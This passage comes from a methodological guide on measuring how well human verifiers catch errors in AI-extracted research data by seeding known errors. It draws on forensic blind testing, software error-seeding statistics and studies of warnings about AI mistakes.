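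The choice of seeding rate also depends on the AI's natural error rate. Adding one error per 100 values makes little difference if the AI already gets 14 per 100 wrong, but doubles the error rate if it gets one wrong. Even doubling may be acceptable when errors stay rare. Evans and colleagues roughly tripled the share of clinic cases with cancer, from 0.3% to 1%, and considered the change too small to matter. Teams should report the seeding rate and their estimate of the natural error rate alongside the detection rate.

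A burst of planted errors may be useful as training to keep checkers alert, but the team should not use its results to estimate ordinary performance. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of reducing the prevalence effect, including slower responses and pairs of searchers. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve detection over having two people screen each case.

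### From images to tables

None of these experiments involved checking extracted data, but the effect appears in many kinds of search, including letters on a screen, baggage images, skin lesions and road hazards. It also doesn't depend on signals being brief. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older studies of vigilance used brief signals, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A research paper likewise stays available to the person checking data extracted from it.

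Checking a table differs from visual search because the verifier usually has a specific number to compare. Once the verifier has found "212 randomised" in the flow diagram, there is little left to search for. Checking a cell marked "not reported" is much more like reading a mammogram, because the verifier has to decide when to stop searching. If rare errors make people give up sooner, detection should fall most for false "not reported" entries. Rare errors could also lead a verifier to skip the comparison altogether, but that would be a different process from ending a search early.

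Only three or four in every 1,000 women screened by mammography have cancer, and AI extraction errors are usually much more common. They may still be rare enough that checkers miss more of them, because laboratory studies treat 10% as low prevalence. Better models will make them rarer still.

Teams can therefore expect verifiers to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, but they should not expect that share to rise from 12% to 30%. A team that wants its own figure can plant the same mix of errors at two rates, such as one per 100 values in some batches and ten per 100 in others. It should assign the rates to batches at random and have the same verifiers check batches at both rates.

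### How a crime laboratory plants its tests

The Houston Forensic Science Center, a public laboratory that mainly serves the city's police, has put mock cases into its ordinary work since 2015. Its Quality Division, which is separate from the laboratory sections and reports directly to senior management, prepares and submits them.

Hundl and colleagues describe how the staff disguise mock cases as real ones. Before starting, the staff studied the packaging, wording and types of offence in real submissions. For a mock drink-driving case, they buy blood with a known alcohol concentration, remove the supplier's label and seal the tubes in a standard police kit. They invent a suspect with a name, a date of birth and a driving licence number, and take a case number from the police records system. Several officers have allowed the division to submit requests in their names. The division tells the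 officer about each request, so that an analyst who phones with a question won't discover that the officer has never heard of the case.

Between September 2015 and the end of 2018, the laboratory completed 901 mock cases, and analysts recognised 51 of them, or about 6%. The share was 3% in toxicology and 11% in seized drugs. Small details gave the cases away:

- The handwriting on the forms was too neat for a police officer.
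- Several blood kits with consecutive case numbers arrived in the same batch.
- Two analysts who worked near each other noticed that their drug samples gave almost identical readings.
- A gun came from the laboratory's own reference collection.
- The record of who had handled an item included the Quality Division.

Verifiers in an extraction audit may recognise planted errors because the values have different spacing, one batch contains several similar errors, two verifiers compare notes, or the file history shows the auditor's name. The Houston programme, where similar clues arise, asks analysts to report the cases they recognise and give their reasons, then uses the answers to improve the disguise. Analysts receive a gift card for a correct guess and pay a dollar for a wrong one, although Hundl and colleagues say that this made analysts hyperaware of the programme.

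People who recognize a test may answer differently, and the test also becomes less realistic. Undark (2026) describes a 2025 paper by the psychologist Nicholas Scurich and Houston staff, which found that firearms examiners' results changed when they discovered that a case was a test. After the audit, a review team should therefore ask verifiers whether they suspected that any values were seeded, and calculate the detection rate with and without those values.

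The Houston Forensic Science Center's Quality Division aimed to submit mock cases equal to about 5% of each section's monthly casework. It submitted 350 in 2024, according to the center's *Board Packet 01.9.26* (2026). A review team can't simply copy the 5%, because a mock case is more like a whole study than a single value. If each study had 40 fields and the team planted one error in 5% of studies, there would be one planted error per 800 values.

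Some of the mock cases test for false alarms, as unaltered cells do in an extraction audit. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in Blood Alcohol Analysis* reports that 89 of 317 blood samples the laboratory submitted up to July 2018 contained no alcohol.

All 901 completed cases met the laboratory's standard, but an answer could meet it without being correct. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners never wrongly matched or wrongly excluded a pair of bullets or cartridge cases in 51 mock cases. But in 40% of the comparisons they answered "inconclusive" when a true answer existed, and the laboratory counted these answers as satisfactory. The laboratory had deliberately chosen many hard items, so the 40% does not describe its normal casework.

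The answer key can also be incomplete or wrong. Firearms staff mark test bullets with ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, to record which gun fired which bullet. For 12 comparisons, someone had forgotten the mark or it had rubbed off, so nobody could establish the right answer. In another section, the Quality Division accidentally contaminated a cocaine sample with methamphetamine. The analyst correctly reported both drugs, but the key listed only cocaine.

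Houston also takes care to keep mock evidence out of real criminal databases. It files mock fingerprints under five aliases in a local database. The invented offences are all non-violent property crimes, because the laboratory's rules would send prints from more serious cases to state and federal systems. An internal list of staff and purchased DNA profiles stops mock DNA from entering the national database. Mock bullets and cartridge cases bypass the national ballistics system, but their packaging suggests they have already been through it.

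The laboratory still uses declared tests, which its accreditation requires. The Houston Forensic Science Center's *HFSC Quality Manual* (2025) states that the mock cases are not meant to replace them. Review teams could similarly use a test set to test whether new verifiers understand the fields, and planted errors in ordinary work to measure how well they check from day to day. A team without a quality division would have to find the auditor elsewhere. *Solving Daubert’s Dilemma for the Forensic Sciences Through Blind Testing* notes that smaller crime laboratories have the same problem.

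### Removing every planted error

The errors should come out as soon as a verifier has finished a batch, not at the end of the review. The shorter the time they spend in the table, the fewer chances anyone has to copy them. For a live table, the steps are:

1. **Lock the batch** and save the verifier's version, which the auditor will need to count catches and misses.
2. **Restore the originals automatically.** A script reads the sealed list and puts back the original value and quotation in every planted cell, whether or not the verifier caught the error.
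3. **Recalculate derived values**, such as a standard deviation that the software worked out from a planted standard error.
4. **Compare the files.** Someone other than the auditor compares the restored table, cell by cell, with the locked copy of the AI's output and the log of the verifier's changes.
5. **Release the data.** The analysis program should refuse to run on a table that has not passed the comparison.

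The script must restore individual cells, because replacing the whole table with the locked copy would remove the planted errors but also undo the verifier's corrections of natural errors.

Suppose the verifiers changed 260 cells, 28 of which held planted errors. After restoration, the table should differ from the AI's original output in exactly the other 232 cells. A 233rd difference means a planted error is still there or somebody made a change without logging it. One lost correction and one remaining error would leave the total at 232, so the comparison has to be made cell by cell.

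If a verifier replaces a planted 103 with 98, but the list gives the original value as 100, a third person should check the paper. The verifier may have introduced a new error, or the list may be wrong, as it was for Houston's cocaine sample.

Restoring the cells doesn't remove every effect of a planted error. A verifier who accepts a false "not reported" for serious adverse events may write "harms not reported" in the notes, and a colleague may copy that into the draft. A verifier who sees the wrong arm's mean under "treatment" may change the other arm's mean to match. Someone should therefore read all the notes and changes for each study that had a planted error. The team should also keep unrestored tables away from the AI, or it may receive planted values as examples of correct extraction.

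Houston's manual requires staff to track changes to completed electronic examination records, so that others can see what changed and who changed it. A review needs the same kind of permanent record of each error planted and each original value restored, but the verifier must not see it during the audit.

Before planting anything, the team should also agree on when to stop early and restore everything:

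- Someone has exported, shared or analysed the table before its release.
- The auditor finds a planted error that is not on the list, or can't find a listed cell.
- A guideline panel or another outside group urgently needs the data.
- A verifier misses nearly all the easy errors. The natural errors are then probably getting through too, and rechecking the data matters more than finishing the audit.
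- The removal date has passed, even if the verifier has not reached the planted values.

The removal date matters because planted items can wait in a queue like any other work. Houston's Quality Division submitted 12 mock firearms cases in 2025, but the firearms section analysed only one that year, according to the board's figures.

### Living reviews

A planted error left in the data is more dangerous in a living review, where the team adds new studies as they appear. The verifiers for each update normally check only the new studies, so the error can enter every later analysis without anyone looking at it again.

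The team should remove every planted error from the table before closing an update. It should label the sealed list with the update's version number and keep the list for as long as the review is being updated. Before each new analysis, a script can check every cell that has ever held a planted error and stop if the planted value is back, since someone may have restored an old backup or pasted in rows from an earlier spreadsheet. If a later check of the paper shows that a planted value was right, the team should record this so that the script accepts the value.

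If an error gets into a published update, the list shows what to correct. The team should then rerun the affected analyses, publish a correction and tell anyone who has reused the data.

Updates are also often too small to audit on their own. An update that adds five studies with 40 fields each has 200 values, so planting one error per 100 values gives only two errors. The team can combine results from many updates, as long as it removes the planted errors from each update before publication and records any change of AI model.

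## Calculating detection rates and the errors left behind

Suppose a review has 50 studies with 40 fields each, or 2,000 values. The auditor plants 40 errors, and the verifiers catch 30 of them. They also find 60 natural errors. From these counts, the team can estimate how many of the AI's own mistakes are still in the table:

1. **Detection rate:** 30 ÷ 40 = 75%.
2. **Natural errors at the start:** if the verifiers caught natural errors at the same rate, the 60 they found are 75% of the total, which is 60 ÷ 0.75 = 80.
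3. **Natural errors left:** 80 − 60 = 20. Once the planted errors are out, about 1% of the 2,000 values are still wrong.

The 60 should include only errors that someone has confirmed against the papers. Suppose the verifiers flagged 98 unaltered values, and 38 of them were correct. A team that counted all 98 as errors would estimate 98 ÷ 0.75 ≈ 131 natural errors, with 33 left undetected instead of 20.

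Forty planted errors are a small sample, so the true detection rate could be well above or below 75%. The Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate a range for a proportion, uses the observed rate p, the number of planted errors n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence:

centre = (p + z²/2n) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 72.8%

half-width = z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²) ÷ (1 + z²/n) = 13.0 percentage points

The interval therefore runs from about 60% to 86%. At a detection rate of 86%, finding 60 natural errors would mean there were about 70 in total, with 10 still undetected. At 60%, there would be 100 in total, with 40 undetected.

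The range of 10 to 40 reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate. Even if the rate were exactly 75%, verifiers facing 80 natural errors might catch 55 or 65 by chance. Allowing for this variation too widens the range to about 8 to 47. Neither range accounts for the possibility that natural errors are harder to spot than planted ones, or that misses cluster in the same papers.

### Mills's bugs and Strayhorn's known errors

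Harlan Mills set out the method for software in his 1972 IBM report, *On the Statistical Validation of Computer Programs*. *Seeding/Tagging Estimation of Software Errors*, a 1977 report from the Polytechnic Institute of New York, credits him with the idea and compares planted errors to the fish biologists tag when estimating a population. The biologists catch some fish, tag them, put them back and count how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch.

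If t is the number of planted errors, c the number of those caught, and s the number of errors caught in all, planted or not, the estimated total number of errors is s × t ÷ c. In the example, that is 90 × 40 ÷ 30 = 120. Subtracting the 40 planted errors leaves an estimated 80 that were already in the data.

With small numbers, this estimate tends to be too high, because a c that is low by chance raises it more than a c that is high by the same amount lowers it. The 1977 report gives a correction, (s + 1)(t + 1) ÷ (c + 1) − 1. In the example, it only lowers the estimate of natural errors from 80 to 79, but it matters in a tiny audit. If verifiers catch 2 of 10 planted errors and find 10 natural ones, the simple formula gives 50 natural errors and the corrected one about 37.

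Strayhorn applied the idea to research data in *The American Statistician* in 1990, calling it the "known errors method". Madigan and York (1993) quote his procedure in *Bayesian Graphical Models for Discrete Data*. One staff member enters the data, a second plants errors and records where they are, and a third checks the whole set. This is essentially a seeded-error audit of data entered by a person instead of extracted by an AI.

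Strayhorn gave confidence intervals for the errors left behind, but West and Winkler heavily criticised his analysis in 1991 and offered a Bayesian one. A Bayesian analysis starts with a range of possible rates and updates it with the results. Madigan and York argue that Bayesian output is much easier to interpret than Strayhorn's intervals because it gives a probability for each possible number of remaining errors. The range of 8 to 47 above comes from a Bayesian calculation that starts by treating all detection rates and all natural error rates as equally likely.

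### If natural errors are harder to find

The estimate of 20 remaining errors depends on several assumptions:

- Verifiers catch planted and natural errors at the same average rate.
- Every planted value is wrong, and every natural error counted is a real one.
- Planting errors has not changed how carefully the verifiers work.

The first is usually the weakest. The table shows what happens if the verifiers catch 75% of planted errors but a different share of natural ones. In each row, they have found 60 natural errors.

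| True detection rate for natural errors | Natural errors at the start | Natural errors left |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 71 | 11 |
| 75% | 80 | 20 |
| 65% | 92 | 32 |
| 50% | 120 | 60 |
| 40% | 150 | 90 |

If verifiers catch only half of the natural errors, the true number left is three times the audit's estimate. Planting more errors of the same kind won't correct the estimate, because it only narrows the interval around the wrong rate.

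A gap this large is plausible, at least for automated checks. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, tested a system that decides whether to show an AI's answer to a database question. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors based on its AI-judged checks, but only 43.7% of answers with real errors based on its overall score. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first is for individual checks tested on the errors they were built to catch. If human verifiers had a similar gap and caught only 43.7% of natural errors, 77 errors would remain in the example.

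An invented example in the 1977 report shows why the mix of errors matters. A program has 2,000 bugs: 1,200 easy, 600 medium and 200 hard. One debugger finds 500, of which 400 are easy. A second finds 580, none of them hard, including 170 that the first also found. Treating all bugs alike gives an estimated total of 580 × 500 ÷ 170, or about 1,706, which is too low because both debuggers mostly found easy bugs.

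In another version, 100 of the 2,000 bugs are planted, split 60, 30 and 10 between the three levels to match the program. The second debugger again finds 580 bugs, including 29 planted ones. The estimate is 580 × 100 ÷ 29 = 2,000, which is correct even though the debugger found no hard bugs. The estimate therefore works even if a review team's verifiers miss the hardest errors, as long as the team plants such errors in the right proportion.

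If the mix turns out to be wrong, the team can do the calculation separately for each type. Suppose the 40 planted errors were half wrong numbers and half false "not reported" entries, but most natural errors were of the second type:

| Type | Planted errors caught | Natural errors found | Estimated total | Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong number | 18 of 20 (90%) | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| False "not reported" | 12 of 20 (60%) | 42 | 70 | 28 |
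| **Both** | **30 of 40 (75%)** | **60** | **90** | **30** |

The combined calculation gives 20 remaining errors, and the separate one gives 30. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), which tests AI reviewers on papers with 100 planted errors, suggests the same kind of adjustment. If reviewers catch only 10% of one type of error, one would assume the papers contain ten times as many errors of that type as the reviewers found.

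This adjustment becomes unreliable when the counts are small. If verifiers catch 1 of 10 planted errors of some type, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 2% to 40%, so the right multiplier could be from 2.5 to 56. If they catch none, the method gives no estimate for that type, and the team has to check a sample of those fields against the papers.

### How many errors to plant

The table shows how the range narrows as the auditor plants more errors. The detection rate is 75% in every row except the first, where 8 of 10 is the nearest possible result. The last column assumes that verifiers found 60 natural errors. Like the range of 10 to 40 above, it reflects only the uncertainty in the detection rate.

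| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval for the detection rate | Width | Natural errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 | 49% to 94% | 45 points | 4 to 62 |
| 20 | 15 | 53% to 89% | 36 points | 8 to 53 |
| 40 | 30 | 60% to 86% | 26 points | 10 to 40 |
| 100 | 75 | 66% to 82% | 17 points | 13 to 31 |

With ten seeded errors, a team can tell that checking has broken down completely, but little else. With 40, it can tell a detection rate of 75% from one of 50%, which is often enough to decide whether to change the process. Going from 40 to 100 narrows the confidence interval by only nine percentage points.

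A perfect score can also be misleading. Suppose verifiers catch all 20 seeded errors. If their true miss rate is m, their chance of doing this is (1 − m)²⁰, which falls to 5% when m is about 14%. A true miss rate of up to 14% is therefore compatible with a perfect score. If the same verifiers had found 60 natural errors, about ten more could remain. To bring the upper limit on the miss rate below 5%, they would have to catch every one of at least 59 seeded errors.

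QATestLab's *Estimation of Number of Errors. Mills Model. Part II* describes the extreme case, in which a tester plants one bug, finds it and declares the program free of bugs. Mills added a measure of confidence to prevent this. Teams can avoid the same mistake by setting their target for the lower end of the interval instead of the detection rate itself. If a team wants to be confident that its verifiers catch at least 70% of errors, catching 30 out of 40 seeded errors is not enough, because the interval goes down to 60%. NIST, the US standards agency, also uses confidence bounds in its guidance on deciding whether an instrument has passed a test.

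### Several errors in one paper

The intervals above assume that each planted error is an independent test. But a verifier who never opens a paper will probably miss most of the errors planted in it, and one who reads it carefully may catch them all. Four errors in the same paper therefore give a less precise estimate of the detection rate than four errors in different papers.

Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect Result*, shows how much this can matter. Kwon ran AI code-review systems three times on each of eight cases with planted defects. One found the defect in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If the attempts were independent, equally good systems would differ this much by chance only 1.7% of the time. But when Kwon compared the eight cases instead, the figure rose to 6.25%, above the usual 5% limit.

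The four systems and eight cases made 32 combinations, each tested three times. In 21 of these, the system either found the defect every time or missed it every time. If the attempts had been independent, with the same success rates, about 14 combinations would have been this consistent. Kwon repeated the test on the same defect, whereas an extraction audit may have several different errors in one paper. Both practices can make a sample look larger than it is.

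A common correction divides the number of planted errors by 1 + (m − 1) × r, where m is the number of errors per paper and r is the correlation between results in the same paper. If the auditor put all 40 errors into ten papers, four in each, and r were 0.5, they would count as only 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16 independent errors. The interval around 75% would then be about 50% to 90%. If the errors were placed at random across the 50 papers, about 28 papers would contain at least one. The 40 errors would then count as about 29 independent errors, and the interval would be 57% to 87%. The r of 0.5 is only an example, and each team has to estimate its own.

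A team with a statistician can avoid choosing r by using a bootstrap. The computer draws 50 papers at random from the 50 in the review, allowing repeats, and recalculates the detection rate and the number of errors left. It does this several thousand times and reports the middle 95% of the results. This range allows for both clustering and luck in finding the natural errors, because each draw keeps all of a paper's planted and natural errors together.

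### Comparing individual verifiers

Judging a team takes far fewer planted errors than ranking its members. If four verifiers share the 40 planted errors equally, each gets only ten. Suppose all four have a true detection rate of 75%. More than half the time, chance alone will put the best score at least three errors above the worst, for example 9 out of 10 against 6. A manager could then reward the first verifier and retrain the second, even though they are equally good.

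The auditor needs about 290 planted errors per verifier to have an 80% chance of distinguishing one who catches 80% of errors from one who catches 70%. At the example's rate of one planted error per 50 values, each verifier would have to check 14,500 values. Distinguishing 85% from 65% takes about 73 errors per verifier. These figures are for comparing two verifiers, so ranking four takes more errors.

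The papers can also differ in difficulty. If one verifier gets the badly scanned papers, a lower score may reflect the scans. Giving everyone the same test set removes this problem, but not the problem of small numbers.

A small audit can still identify a very poor verifier. Someone with a true detection rate of 75% has less than a 1% chance of catching three or fewer of ten seeded errors. A score that low is a good reason to look at the person's source-opening log and recheck a few of their papers.

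### False flags, sensitivity and bias

The team also needs the false-flag rate to tell whether a high detection rate comes from good checking or from flagging almost everything. In the example, about 1,880 of the 2,000 values were right when the verifiers received them (2,000 minus 40 planted and 80 natural errors). The verifiers wrongly flagged 38 of these, or 2%.

If the auditor confirmed in advance that 100 unaltered cells were correct and verifiers flagged two of them, the estimated false-alarm rate would also be 2%, with an interval of about 0.6% to 7%. Small control groups are a common weakness of planted-error tests. In *From Prose to Properties* (2026), which compares automated ways of finding faults in research claims, no method raised a false alarm on 19 valid controls. That result is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to 15%, by the same calculation as for 20 catches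 out of 20.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out signals from noise, separates two reasons for a low detection rate. A verifier may be bad at telling right values from wrong ones (low **sensitivity**), or may notice possible errors but be reluctant to flag them (a strict **response bias**). The usual measures are

sensitivity: d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-flag rate)

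response bias: c = −½ × [z(detection rate) + z(false-flag rate)]

Here z turns a percentage into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 75% becomes 0.67 and 2% becomes −2.05. A higher d′ means the verifier is better at telling errors from correct values. A positive c means the verifier is reluctant to flag, and a negative c means they flag readily.

| Verifier | Detection rate | False-flag rate | d′ | c |
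|---|---|---|---|---|
| The running example | 75% | 2% | 2.73 | 0.69 |
| Flags more readily | 93% | 10% | 2.76 | −0.10 |
| Discriminates less well | 75% | 10% | 1.96 | 0.30 |
| Flags three-quarters of values at random | 75% | 75% | 0 | −0.67 |

The first two verifiers are about equally good at telling correct values from incorrect ones, but the second catches more errors by flagging more values. In the example, this would leave about 6 natural errors instead of 20, but false flags would rise from 38 to 188. That could be worthwhile for main outcomes, where a missed error matters a lot. The team could achieve this without extra training by asking verifiers to flag anything doubtful.

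The formula for d′ doesn't work when the hit rate or the false-alarm rate is exactly 100%, so d′ can't be calculated for a verifier who flags everything. But whenever the two rates are equal, as they are in this case, the verifier is not distinguishing errors from correct entries.

In the mammogram experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, sensitivity rose from about 1.37 in the clinic to 1.79 in the test session, and c fell from 0.16 to −0.28. The radiologists therefore seem to have flagged mammograms more readily in the test session, and perhaps also to have been better at telling cancers from normal mammograms, though 50 cancers are too few to be sure.

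The measures d′ and c assume that verifiers judge how suspicious each value looks, but people don't always check tables this way. Someone who checks three-quarters of the papers perfectly and approves the rest unread has a detection rate of 75% and a false-flag rate of 0%. Judged by d′ and c, this person would seem very discriminating but strict about what to flag, when the real problem is the unread papers. Teams should therefore always report the detection and false-flag rates and treat d′ and c as optional.

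An audit can also count how many of the caught errors the verifiers corrected. If they replaced 3 of the 30 caught errors with another wrong value, they repaired only 27 of the 40 seeded errors, or 67.5%. At that rate, 26 of the 80 natural errors would still be wrong: the 20 that nobody noticed and 6 bad corrections. A checker can also reject a faulty item because of some other defect, so *From Prose to Properties* reports correct verdicts separately from detected faults. In an audit, a note such as "wrong, see Table 2" helps to show which error the verifier noticed.

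### Extracting a sample again

Strayhorn's other approach, the duplicate performance method, works without planted errors. Two people enter the same data and someone settles the differences from the original record, as in independent double extraction. The only errors left are those where both people were wrong and the comparison did not reveal it. If both rarely make mistakes and their mistakes are independent, there will be few of these.

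In a hypothetical case from Madigan and York, two people each make 50 detected errors in 5,000 records. The chance that no undetected error remains is 59%, and the chance that exactly one remains is 31%. If each person makes 25 detected errors instead, the chance that no undetected error remains is 87%. In tiny data sets, the result depends heavily on the analyst's starting assumptions. For 20 records with two and three errors, Madigan and York get a 54% chance that none remain, whereas West and Winkler get 27%.

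A review team can adapt this method by having someone re-extract a random sample of the verified values without seeing the table. A third person then checks any differences against the papers. If 1% of the verified values are still wrong, a sample of 200 will contain two errors on average, but about 13% of such samples will contain none.

If the sample does contain two errors, the 95% interval for the share still wrong is about 0.3% to 3.6%, or roughly 5 to 71 errors in the whole table. This is wider than the audit's interval of 8 to 47. A sample of about 400 values, a fifth of the table, would give precision similar to the audit's.

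The sample measures natural errors directly, so it doesn't matter whether planted errors resemble them. But it misses any mistake that the second extractor repeats, such as a misreading of a vague definition. It's also hard to tell from two remaining errors why the verifiers missed them, whereas ten planted errors that the team missed come with a record of their types and positions.

The two methods work well together because the sample can test the audit's estimate. If the audit predicts that 1% of values are still wrong but a sample of 200 contains ten errors (5%), natural errors are probably harder to catch than the planted ones. Even the top of the audit's range, 47 errors, would mean only about five in the sample.

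*Measuring Data Quality* (2024), a guideline from the Society for Clinical Data Management (SCDM), calls for clinical trial teams to do at least one quality assessment before they lock the data and to set acceptable error rates for critical variables. A review team could similarly accept errors in 1% of background fields but require a lower rate for main outcomes. It would then have to sample the main outcomes separately, since a general sample of 200 might include only a few.

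The total can also be estimated without planted errors if two verifiers check the same AI table. Suppose the first finds 60 natural errors and the second finds 56, with 42 in common. The first verifier caught 42 of the second's 56, or 75%. If those 60 errors are 75% of the total, the total is again 80. Together they found 74, so about six remain. According to the 1977 software report, this estimate is too low if some errors are hard for everyone, because both verifiers find mostly the easy ones. It is too high if they search in different ways and therefore find few of the same errors. For larger groups of checkers, *A Data Quality Metric (DQM)* (2016) proposes estimating undetected errors with methods used to estimate the number of unseen species.

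### Reading the pattern of misses

Suppose Team C and Team D each catch 30 of 40 planted errors, ten of each type:

| Type of planted error | Team C | Team D |
|---|---|---|
| Invented value, with the right one in the main table | 10 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Value from the wrong arm | 10 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| False "not reported" | 6 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Standard error given as standard deviation | 4 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

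Team C caught every error that checking the main table would reveal, so its verifiers are almost certainly opening the papers. They seem to need help searching for missing values and recognising standard errors.

Team D missed five errors that were visible in the main table. If the two teams were equally good at catching such errors, all five misses would fall on one team only about 5% of the time. Team D's verifiers did well on standard errors, so lack of knowledge doesn't obviously explain the misses, and they may not be opening some papers.

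Sorting Team D's misses by paper can test this. If its ten misses come from five papers in which it caught nothing, somebody probably skipped those papers, and the source-opening log may confirm it. If the misses are scattered among papers where the team caught other errors, the verifiers more likely checked some fields and skimmed others.

For hard errors, the team can return to each missed value after the audit and show the verifier the relevant passage:

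- **The verifier sees the mistake at once.** They probably didn't find the passage the first time, or stopped looking too early.
- **The verifier still thinks the value is right, but colleagues disagree.** The verifier probably needs training, for example on the difference between standard errors and standard deviations.
- **Several verifiers think the value is right.** The definition is probably unclear, or the planted value was defensible and should not have counted as an error.

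Unclear rules can account for many misses. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026), AI auditors looked for defects in 110 faulty pieces of work and missed 57 of them in all of the first 20 readings. Most of the 57 had failures that the written specification did not settle either way. Auditors could still find some defects where the rules were unclear. Two raters agreed that the specification left 68 of the 110 cases undetermined, and 43 of those 68 were each flagged in at least one reading from a larger set.

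Even 20 misses do not prove that an error is undetectable. If each independent reading has a 5% chance of catching it, all 20 will miss it 36% of the time. If four verifiers check the same test set and each has a 40% chance of catching an error, all four will miss it about 13% of the time. When everyone misses an error, the team should therefore ask the verifiers how they understood the field before rewriting its definition.

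## How reviewers react when they know errors are planted

The meaning of a 75% detection rate depends on whether the verifiers thought they were doing ordinary work or had just been told to look for planted errors. A team can tell its verifiers nothing, tell them that planted errors may turn up at some point, or tell them that a particular batch contains some.

| What verifiers know | What the detection rate describes | Main drawback |
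|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Ordinary checking | The team deceives its own members, and the secret lasts only until one of them finds out |
| A programme exists, but not when or where | Checking under a standing possibility of tests | Verifiers may be more careful than they were before the notice |
| This batch contains planted errors | Roughly the best the verifiers can do | The result may be far better than on an ordinary day |

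The drawback in the second row matters little if the programme is permanent, because verifiers then check every batch under the same notice and the audit measures the checking that produces the review's data. If the notice covers only one month, the result applies only to that month, and detection may fall afterwards.

A team can also compare results under a general notice with results from an announced test to help explain why verifiers miss errors. Suppose verifiers catch 24 of 40 planted errors (60%) in ordinary batches and 34 of 40 (85%) in a batch they know is a test. The same people find many more errors when they know they are being tested, so inattention or time pressure probably causes most of the misses in ordinary work. Training would mainly help with the 15% they miss even in the test. The ordinary and test batches need the same mix and rate of errors because of the prevalence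 effect. With only 40 errors in each condition, the 95% interval for the 25-point gap is about 6 to 44 points.

### Blind and announced tests in laboratories

In a 1985 JAMA study, Hugh Hansen and colleagues at the US Centers for Disease Control concluded that drug-testing laboratories took greater care with samples they knew to be tests. They studied 13 laboratories that tested urine for 262 methadone clinics. The clinics sent in prepared samples as if they came from ordinary patients. The laboratories' error rates ranged from 11% to 94% for samples containing barbiturates and from 0% to 33% for those containing methadone. The 1977 laboratory study mentioned earlier supports the same conclusion.

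Testing whether people try harder on announced samples than on disguised ones requires the same kinds of sample in both conditions. Otherwise, a higher error rate on the disguised samples could arise because they were more difficult, for example because they contained less of the drug. *Assessment of laboratory quality in urine drug testing* (Davis, Hawks and Blanke, 1988) describes a pilot study that sent urine samples to 50 commercial laboratories, some openly and some in disguise. Some samples contained commonly abused drugs, added at concentrations typical of casual use, and the rest were drug-free blanks. A review team can do much the same by planting the same types of error in an announced test set and in ordinary batches, and using some values confirmed in advance as correct for its blanks.

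The 50 laboratories had volunteered, so they presumably knew that disguised samples might arrive, but not which samples were disguised. The radiologists in the mammogram experiment had also agreed to take part, yet they missed far more cancers in the clinic than in the test session. This is encouraging for a team that wants to tell its verifiers about the programme and still measure something close to ordinary work.

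### Warnings about AI errors

A notice about planted errors is partly a warning that some of the AI's values are wrong. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested such warnings in three experiments. Participants played clinicians who diagnosed an invented disease by judging whether pictures of tissue had more dark or light cells. After passing a practice round without the AI, they judged 60 pictures, each with a diagnosis suggested by a simulated AI. The AI was wrong on ten pictures, all with a narrow majority of the same colour.

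| Experiment | What participants read or saw | Errors on the ten pictures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (175 students) | "20% of the recommendations" are wrong | 13% |
| | 80% of the recommendations are correct | 20% |
| | Nothing about accuracy | 29% |
| 2 (198 people online) | AI can be biased and make mistakes | 17% |
| | No warning | About 30% |
| 3 (243 people online) | The same warning as in experiment 2 | 32% |
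| | No warning | 35% |
| | The warning, but no AI suggestions | 4% |

In the first experiment, the warning about a 20% error rate made a statistically clear difference only in the last five of the ten pictures, when unwarned participants increasingly followed the AI. Vicente and Matute recommend telling people how often an AI is wrong rather than how often it is right, but the difference between those two messages when compared directly, 13% against 20%, could easily be due to chance.

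Participants who had read nothing about accuracy estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. The true figure was 17%, and the other two groups' estimates were further off. Yet this group followed more of the AI's wrong suggestions than either of the others. A verifier may likewise know that the AI makes mistakes and still accept a mistake on the screen.

The second and third experiments used the same warning, which cut errors by about 13 percentage points in one and by 3 in the other. People varied so much that chance could produce a difference of this size. A rough calculation from the published averages and spreads gives a combined effect of about 9 points, with a 95% interval from roughly 1 to 16, so the warning probably helps somewhat. But it doesn't come close to undoing the harm of seeing a wrong answer, since people who worked without the AI made errors on only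 4% of the same pictures.

Vicente and Matute also switched the AI off and gave everyone 25 more pictures. In the third experiment, people who had used the AI without a warning then made errors on 24% of the critical pictures, compared with 15% of those who had been warned and 6% of those who had never seen a suggestion. The researchers take this as evidence that the warning protected people from learning the AI's bias, but the difference between the warned and unwarned groups was not significant. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from the group without AI.

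Warned participants did not reject noticeably more of the AI's correct suggestions, so a general warning need not cause many false flags. But nobody in these experiments was going to count each person's misses and discuss them afterwards. An audit notice adds that prospect and could affect both detection and false flags more strongly.

### Experiencing a failure

People seem to learn more from encountering an error than from reading that errors occur, but what they learn is narrow. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and suggested what was wrong. The researchers told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. During training, the aid then missed two of the ten faults for half of the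 students and worked perfectly for the rest.

In the main session, the aid handled eleven faults correctly, failed to report two and misdiagnosed the last one. At the first unreported fault, 80% of the students who had only read the warning missed it, compared with 18% of those who had already experienced such failures. At the second, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one failure had apparently made the first group more watchful than the warning alone had.

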